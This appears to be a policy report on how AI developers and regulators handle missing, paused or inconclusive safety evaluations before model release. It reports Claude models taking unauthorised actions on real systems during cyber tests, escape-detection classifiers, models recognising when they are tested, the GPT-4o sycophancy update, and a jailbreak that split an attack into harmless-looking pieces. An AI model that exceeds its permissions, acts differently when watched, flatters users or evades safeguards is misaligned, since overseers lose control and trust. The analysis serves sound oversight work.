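Suppose the missing check is an expert trial of whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. The experts won't be available for three weeks. The previous model stayed below the danger threshold, an early snapshot of the new one did too, and a short set of automated questions produced low scores. The product team asks to release the new model to 2% of users.

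The rule does not allow the model to be released on this evidence. The previous model's good result came from different weights, and the snapshot may have been weaker than the final model. The short questions test what a model knows more than how well it can guide someone through practical work. Releasing the model to a few users would not provide the missing evidence, since a malicious user is unlikely to report that it was helpful. Withdrawing the model later would end that user's access, but they would still have the advice.

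The developer can wait three weeks for the evaluation to finish, or it can treat the model as if it had crossed the danger threshold and release it with the safeguards that such a model requires. The second option isn't a waiver, because the missing result counts as a bad one. The safeguards must have passed their own tests on the new model. This option doesn't work for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

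Assuming the worst holds up harmless research. Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block most biology research, including work that has nothing to do with weapons. Under the rule, even vetted laboratories could not get a version with looser filters until the trial was complete. The delay is hard on people who study vaccines, but it lasts three weeks, and they can keep using the previous model.

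If delays like this become common, the developer should book the experts before training ends. It can then run the trial on a snapshot as a rehearsal and repeat it on the final model as soon as possible.

### Where drugs and reactors are a poor guide

The rule for PET drugs allows earlier batches to count as evidence because the producer made them in the same way. AI developers deliberately change their methods to make each model more capable than the last. Even if successive models were as alike as batches, there would be too few to rely on. After three models in a row without a serious fault, the true rate of faulty models could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

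Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a long-term goal of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A small update to an existing model is more like another batch of the same product, but it can still go wrong, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

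An AI model, unlike a pump, may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines signs that Claude models recognise tests. Anthropic looked inside the models during its automated behaviour tests and scored how far they treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Scores were high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that the published results do not show how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The same passing score may therefore be weaker evidence for the newer model.

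Industrial rules also rest on decades of research and experience. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI companies cannot wait that long and should adopt imperfect safety practices early, then revise them often, much as they do with their products. That is a good reason to write a conditional-release rule now, even though nobody knows the best deadline or group size. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices in AI may undermine established risk management. Learning by revision also works only if the mistakes are survivable, so the list of checks that nobody may waive should be strict from the start.

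The comparison with PET drugs fits published weights even less well. A developer cannot recall published weights, and a producer usually cannot recall a PET drug. But the drug decays within hours, so a bad batch cannot harm new patients the following week, while copies of the weights do not decay. A developer that wants to publish weights can first run the model on its own servers, finish the slow evaluations there and publish the weights only after all the required results are in.

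## What have AI developers done when a safety evaluation was paused or inconclusive?

A strict rule for conditional release needs a list of checks that a model must pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no such list for the most serious risks. The company explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

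### A policy without a list of tests

The policy instead requires Anthropic to make an argument. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that covers all its released models and some internal ones. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

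Because this policy doesn't require a result from the evaluation, a crashed or cancelled run doesn't stop a release by itself. The people who write or approve the assessment have to notice the missing result and decide that it matters.

Anthropic has a good reason to avoid a permanent list of required tests, because its models quickly become too capable for existing tests. It could instead write a new list for each model before evaluating it.

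Anthropic also allows itself to skip uplift trials, which are expensive tests of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It may skip them if a model does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the result is unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is sensible when a stronger model has already been through the trial, but it can be hard to tell which model is stronger. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology and chemistry tests, and slightly better on some, so Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 was less capable in this field.

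### When a threshold could not be ruled out

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model go ahead only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stricter safeguards in place and assessed the model again. An inconclusive evaluation cannot show that a model is far from a threshold, so a model with an inconclusive result needed the safeguards.

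Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a known biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

The company still treats that threshold the same way. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of evading the safety screening of DNA orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether such a model has crossed the threshold, and assumes that it has. A missing or ambiguous test result then matters much less, because the safeguards are in place regardless of the result.

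In February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model reached a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in its published history of the policy that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy did not strictly require one.

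This was a reasonable response to an uncertain result, because the company did much of what a bad result would have required without having to determine whether the result was bad.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old system. Anthropic's main stated reason is that if one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it notes that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Outsiders can rely on this less than on a commitment, because nobody can tell in advance when the company would choose to pause.

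In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for new evaluations every three months, and it also finished one round three days late. Anthropic disclosed the delay and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testers are worse at bringing out what a model can do. The longer interval meant a new capability could go unnoticed for longer. The US nuclear regulator also relaxed its deadline for missed tests, but with conditions, such as doing the test at the first reasonable opportunity.

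The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. This problem was more important than the three days because it made low scores on those tests weaker evidence of safety than they appeared, although Anthropic believed the effect was small.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written more explicit steps for uncertain results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets its Safety Advisory Group find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the group needs further research to tell. The third finding works as a hold if the release waits for that research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds that are meant to be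 reached before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind then has reason to prepare safeguards for a model that lands between the alert and the danger level, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it made a choice similar to Anthropic's. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution.

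### The pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in outside organisations' test environments. Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026).

Anthropic used the pause to change how its tests run. Until then, it had relied largely on one defence, the setup of the test environment. It added a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape, probing its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation and searched the logs of recent internal evaluations. It found several faulty setups that models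 had used, but no case in which a model had used them to compromise an outside system.

Outside testers had to agree to new practices before they could resume. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to break out, under close supervision, and fix any weaknesses it finds. They should confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it outside the test. Testers should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because a false statement may lead it to doubt that the systems it sees are real.

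By August 31, both the internal and the outside evaluations were running again. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the next day. The August post gives no start or end dates for the pause, so it is unclear how much of the new models' testing period the pause took up.

Pausing was the right decision because the evaluation could damage a stranger's computers, and another week of results would not have justified that. But a deliberate pause still leaves results missing, so any release that depends on them has to wait too. Otherwise, the most dangerous tests become the easiest to skip. This pause ended when new protections were ready, rather than on a set date.

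The new protections can also create gaps, because a run has no final score when the classifier ends the task. A dangerous-capability evaluation should count such a run as unfinished, but the attempt to escape is still evidence about the model.

Tighter isolation can also break a test. In one of Anthropic's automated evaluations, a model plays an attacker and tries up to 400 times to get a safeguarded model to help with a cyberattack. Two of the evaluation's tasks stopped working after Anthropic improved the isolation. The company removed them, added seven others and reran the whole evaluation on all four models, not just the newest, to keep the comparison fair.

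The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the estimate because it was less sure of them than before.

Anthropic also applied strict gates to training. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that reward a model for succeeding. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until a person had reviewed them or a better classifier was ready.

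This followed an earlier freeze in April, when Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. An environment could return only after someone fixed it and it passed a new review. But human reviewers could overrule the warnings, and they sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

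### Which cyber tests were run in September?

Anthropic reports four tests of cyber capability in its September system card. All of them used Mythos 5.1 without safeguards:

- ExploitBench starts from 41 known weaknesses in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos 5.1 wrote complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs.
- OSS-Fuzz asks the model to find weaknesses in up-to-date open-source software without hints. The model reached the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 targets out of about 830. Mythos 5 had managed 13.
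- Firefox 147 starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine. The model turned them into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts.
- ExploitGym contains 869 real weaknesses in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system, with limits of two and six hours. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5.

The table compares these with the tests of cyber capability in the two previous system cards:

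| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firefox 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CyberGym | Yes | No | No, retired as saturated |
| ExploitGym | No | Yes | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench | No | Yes | No, without a stated reason |
| Cyber ranges run by UK AISI | Yes | Yes | No, without a stated reason |

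There is no evidence on whether the two unexplained absences were related to the August pause. Outside organisations did test the September model's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. It did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps.

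The cyber ranges tested whether a model could move through a simulated network of computers, from one machine to the next, until it reached a goal such as stealing data. The four remaining tests do not measure this. In June, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 completed one small company network in six of ten attempts. On a version with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23, according to findings Anthropic published. It did not complete a range that simulated industrial equipment, and UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from that failure.

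Range results matter for how Anthropic classifies cyber risk because they test whether a model can carry an operation through, while the four September tests mostly examine whether it can find or exploit individual weaknesses. A Tier 1 model still needs people's help to complete a large operation, while a Tier 2 model can run one by itself and also develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but noted that it was getting closer to Tier 2. The ranges have limits too, since nobody defends the simulated networks.

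Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 extra cyber filters anyway, so the choice of tier matters less for the public version. But if Anthropic had listed a range as a required check, the September card would have needed to include either a result or a reason for proceeding without one.

### An outside test that was unfinished at release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, while UK AISI was still testing the model's cyber safeguards. The system card includes the interim findings and describes the testing as "ongoing at time of release".

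According to the interim findings, UK AISI's testers had found a jailbreak within a few hours. It got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting weaknesses. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably, but they were working on changes that might achieve this.

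An unfinished attempt to break a safeguard shows the least that an attacker could do, because more testing can only add to the successful attacks already found. A gate also needs an upper limit on what an attacker could do. The June findings showed only the minimum that a skilled attacker could do to the filters, and UK AISI warned that the testing time was too short to measure how strong the safeguards were.

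Anthropic had other evidence from contractors and its own staff, who had attacked the safeguards, and from a public competition that had received about 100,000 attempts on a similar set of safeguards by June 5. The company expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect, and it planned to update them quickly if a general jailbreak became public. It could also withdraw the model, since it had not published the weights.

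That argument is reasonable for a hosted model, and publishing unwelcome interim findings was better than omitting them. But in its account of the test, Anthropic gives no deadline for finishing it and doesn't say what result would reverse the release. A test of safeguards against misuse is also a poor one to finish after release, because attackers can start work on the first day.

### The influence campaign

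The best example of an inconclusive result is the influence test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1. The company divides the risk of harmful manipulation into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated groups. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

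In the test, a model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. The model can create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. The simulation bans some of the model's accounts and limits how often it can post, to see whether it adapts. In one scenario, the model has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it has to find and inflame divisions between groups of people. Each scenario has three levels of difficulty with eight attempts at each, so every model runs 48 campaigns.

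Anthropic reports the median score on the hardest level, out of 32, for versions of its models with reduced safety training:

| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and Claude played the role of the campaign's targets.

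Saturation would be a reason to doubt the high scores only if the Tier 2 range were set so low that models could reach it without being dangerous. The range would then need correcting, preferably before a model had scored in it.

The simulated targets are a better reason for doubt, because a simulated person may be much easier to persuade than a real one, especially when the same family of models plays both the persuader and the target.

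But if simulated targets can never establish Tier 2, no score on this test could have shown that a model was dangerous. The test could only clear a model or come back inconclusive. In July, Anthropic used the same kind of test to conclude that Opus 5 was well below the ability to run such a campaign by itself. A developer that accepts a test's low scores as reassurance should not dismiss its high scores because of how the test works.

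A simple alternative is to assume Tier 2 until better evidence rules it out. In the same system card, Anthropic does this for known biological weapons, where it also has high scores, imperfect tests and no certainty. Treating the two risks alike would be more consistent.

Anthropic is not doing so because nobody has established how well the model works on real people. It is developing a more realistic evaluation and strengthening its protections in the meantime. The fully trained models also refused to take part in either scenario.

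Those refusals are somewhat reassuring, but the scenarios blatantly violated Anthropic's rules, and a real campaign might not. Someone could split it into smaller requests, such as sorting posts, editing texts or repairing a program. In September, Anthropic introduced a separate evaluation that includes disguised requests like these and counts partial help as harmful. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

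If the model is assumed to be in Tier 2, strict filters could block a great deal of legitimate work, probably more than weapons filters do, because persuasion is part of ordinary politics and advertising. This is a good reason to choose the safeguards carefully, for instance by limiting automated accounts more than speechwriting, but it doesn't make the model less likely to be in Tier 2.

A realistic replacement will be hard to build, because nobody should test election manipulation on unsuspecting voters. Researchers could instead study volunteers who know they are in an experiment, and measure whether any change in their beliefs lasts for weeks. Such a study would be slow, and people who expect to be persuaded may react differently. The result will never be conclusive if Anthropic waits for proof that only an unethical experiment could provide.

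### What replaces a saturated test?

A saturated test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, which can happen at scores well below 100%. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known weaknesses in software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The same two models scored 70.8% and 88.4% on the Firefox test, so their results were still distinguishable there. Mythos 5.1 scored 98% on the Firefox test, which leaves little room to measure further improvement because a better model could write at most five more attacks.

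When developers replace an evaluation, they usually choose a harder one. Anthropic contrasts CyberGym, where a model only had to reproduce a weakness, with ExploitGym, where it must turn the weakness into an attack that runs its own code. Giving partial credit also helps. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 measurable steps, so it can detect progress by models that never complete the attack and show where a weaker model gets stuck.

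When a developer retires a dangerous-capability test because models have reached the top score, the last result should stay in force. A model that reached the top score still has the ability after the developer stops measuring it, and its stronger successors probably have it too. If the developer removes the test from the deployment gate without replacing it, the model faces one fewer check because it scored so high.

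Anthropic plans to drop its test of whether models can evade DNA screening because the automatic grading may reject valid designs and accept some that would not work. High and low scores on the test are equally doubtful, so neither should carry over to later assessments.

Developers can also ask experts instead, but expert opinions can vary as much as the results of repeated runs. Three chemists tried to plan a catastrophe with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third found it very weak and rated it 0. An average would not reflect any of these opinions. The developer needs to find out whether the experts asked for different things, had different skills or used the scale differently.

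Anthropic also ran an exercise with five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours for a beneficial task, protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

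This result bears on Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge in this exercise. It still placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise involved only five teams and one defensive task, so it cannot settle whether the model meets the threshold, but it does show that a test that replaces a saturated one may also be inconclusive. Anthropic kept its wider biology safeguards for that threshold.

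The main evidence about AI models' research ability now comes from daily work. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively and concluded that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. The company also checks whether AI has doubled the speed of its progress, and it saw no sustained change of that size. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Evidence from daily work is more realistic than a benchmark and cannot saturate in the same way, but it accumulates slowly. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less by the time of the assessment. These staff also work for the company that wants to release the model, so someone outside needs to see the evidence too.

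### A warning without a test

Expert judgement is useful in a deployment gate only if it can stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because the model had scored well in tests, even though some testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process.

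In its account of the failure, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, would now count as reasons to block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions if necessary, even when a live trial looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early-testing phase in which users could comment before a launch.

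The change in authority matters more than the new test. The new test will catch another model that flatters users, but the next serious fault may be one nobody has thought to measure. People who use the model may notice it first, and they will probably describe it vaguely.

A vague warning is hard to write into a deployment gate, because "slightly off" has no threshold and a single uneasy tester could delay every release. The team can respond to such a warning with a short hold. In the GPT-4o case, testers could have spent a day writing prompts that invite flattery, such as a bad business plan or a reckless decision to stop taking medicine, and compared the old and new models' answers. If the answers had been equally frank, the update could have gone ahead a day late. If the new model had praised the plan, OpenAI would have had its missing test before launch rather than after.

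## Do laws and outside evaluators make a missing evaluation block a release?

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, no law in Europe or the United States required it to run the test it lacked or to delay the release until it could. The European Union and California now have rules for the most capable models. Neither sets a minimum score, and only the European rules cover what a developer should do when it can't find an outside evaluator.

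### In Europe, a gap counts against the model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the largest ones, to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

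Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, and judge the risks acceptable. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must include a safety margin for weaknesses in the evidence, such as tests that did not bring out everything the model can do.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, and one for a company that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still finds nobody, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

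The missing evaluation therefore doesn't block the release by itself, but it can change the outcome when a model scores close to the threshold. Suppose a company's danger threshold on a test is 55%, its model scores 40%, and its usual margin is 10 points. The model qualifies because its score plus the margin is 50%. If no outsider could check the company's work and it doubles the margin to 20 points, the total rises to 60% and the model no longer qualifies. But the code doesn't fix the size of the increase, so the company could add just one point and release the model.

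The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. If a company plans to release a model on Monday, March 1, 2027, the evaluators should start by February 1, and a public call for evaluators should open by January 4. This schedule leaves no time for contracts or public holidays.

Signatories to the EU's AI code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before it goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The extension applies only to the report, so the company still has to do the risk assessment before release.

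The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until the Commission acts, the developer decides whether to release the model and whether its search for an evaluator was good enough.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

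California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law doesn't list any tests, so whether a missing evaluation breaks it depends on what the company promised in its framework. If the company promised to finish a biology trial before release, releasing the model without finishing the trial is a violation. If the framework leaves the choice of tests to the company, as Anthropic's does for the most serious risks, a missing trial may not break any rule.

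Many frameworks leave developers that kind of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against standards from other dangerous industries, and the highest score was 34%. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The review also finds it unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53. The law may encourage vagueness, because a developer that promises a specific test takes on a legal duty that a vaguer competitor avoids.

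The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Nobody can use SB 53 to stop a release, since the state's attorney general can only sue for the fine. The disclosure requirement may matter more than the fine, because a developer that skipped an assessment has to either leave it out of the summary, where outsiders may notice the gap, or make a false statement, which is a separate violation.

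New York came closer to a rule that could block a release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's law, and the agreed changes removed the ban. The law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

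The ban dropped from the final law would not have mentioned missing tests either, but a prosecutor could have argued that releasing an untested model made the risk unreasonable. Under the final law, a prosecutor has to argue that the company broke its own promises.

### The US government's 30 days

The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary procedure for testing frontier models. Government agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

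Under this order, a developer can release a model on the planned date even if officials are still testing it. Officials get access for at most 30 days, and the order sets no minimum. The order also rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The government may have more time before public release than the limit suggests, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does.

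A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An agent task that takes eight days could finish within any of these periods, but a four-month assessment like the one Apollo agreed with OpenAI would take too long for all of them.

The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it or indicated when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comments don't show whether the review was complete when OpenAI released the model. The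 framework may ask developers to wait for a result, but waiting would be voluntary.

A later agreement adds auditors, but neither it nor the deadlines announced since require a release to wait for an audit. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

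However, a Commerce Department export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12. It barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, even inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Trump's executive order of ten days earlier did not prevent this, because its ban on compulsory clearance limits only the new testing procedure and leaves the agencies' existing powers intact.

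Export controls are a poor substitute for a deployment gate. They don't depend on whether a developer has completed any particular evaluation, and in Fable 5's case they took effect three days after the release.

| Rule | Must an evaluation come before release? | Must the model pass? | What if the evaluation cannot happen? | Who can stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the code | Yes | The developer must judge the risks acceptable | For a missing outside evaluation, the added uncertainty counts against the model | The developer; the Commission can order a recall |
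| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework requires it | Only if the framework requires it | It depends on the framework | Nobody under these laws; the state can seek a fine |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | The release can go ahead | Nobody under this order |
| US export controls | No | No | It makes no difference | The Commerce Department |

### When should the government be able to block a model?

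Congress has not passed a law on whether a missing evaluation blocks a release. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

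The bill would also require stricter outside checks for larger developers. Large developers would need a competent third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. Only very large ones would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge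 for the suspension, and that no other part of the government could order one.

The draft would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them periodically. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of these kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This deadline would not start if the assessment were never completed. A periodic assessment may also miss a model that the developer releases between rounds.

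Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that made fraud much easier. The draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their protections earlier, not "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

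Under either proposal, the emergency power depends on evidence that the model is dangerous, so a missing result alone would probably not be enough to use it. If a biology trial did not run, the Commerce Department may have no proof of imminent danger to show the judge, and the developer benefits from its own missing evaluation. There is still a case for a high bar, because a suspension can cut off millions of users and make a company lose its lead, and an official with a grudge could misuse the power. A judge is a sensible protection against that.

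Congress could let the department delay a release for a few weeks if the developer has not completed an evaluation that its own published plan requires, since a short delay needs less evidence than a suspension. The department would only have to show that the result is missing, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe is looming. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is the closest equivalent in either proposal, but it still requires a preliminary determination about the risk.

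An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further than a hold by requiring the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before release, with steep daily fines for developers that do not comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a rule must specify what happens when the government's testers are late. If models must wait, a staff shortage in one office can delay every developer, but if they can be released after a deadline, they may go out untested whenever the office is busy. A deadline that the department could extend once, with written reasons, would be a tolerable compromise for models on the developer's own servers, but not for published weights.

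None of these proposals is close to settled. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In November, Anthropic's draft was still early and private, and was one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

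### When an outside evaluator refuses

An independent evaluator cannot hold up a release unless a law or the developer makes its result a condition. In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 because it did not want its secret questions stored on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

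The refusal followed from a general rule. *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, requires every provider the foundation tests to agree to keep no data. ARC-AGI is meant to show whether a model can handle problems it has not seen before. If the questions leaked into training data, a high score might only show that a model had memorised the answers. The foundation calls this question set "semi-private" because it accepts that some questions may leak whenever it sends the set to another company's servers. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

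Fable 5 was already public, so the refusal did not block its release. That was reasonable because this test measures reasoning, not danger. Artificial Analysis had also tested the model before its launch, so Anthropic had some outside evidence. By October 21, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), an index of models' scores and prices, listed a verified score of 98.5% for Fable 5, so the foundation seems to have tested the model later, at least on the oldest version of the benchmark.

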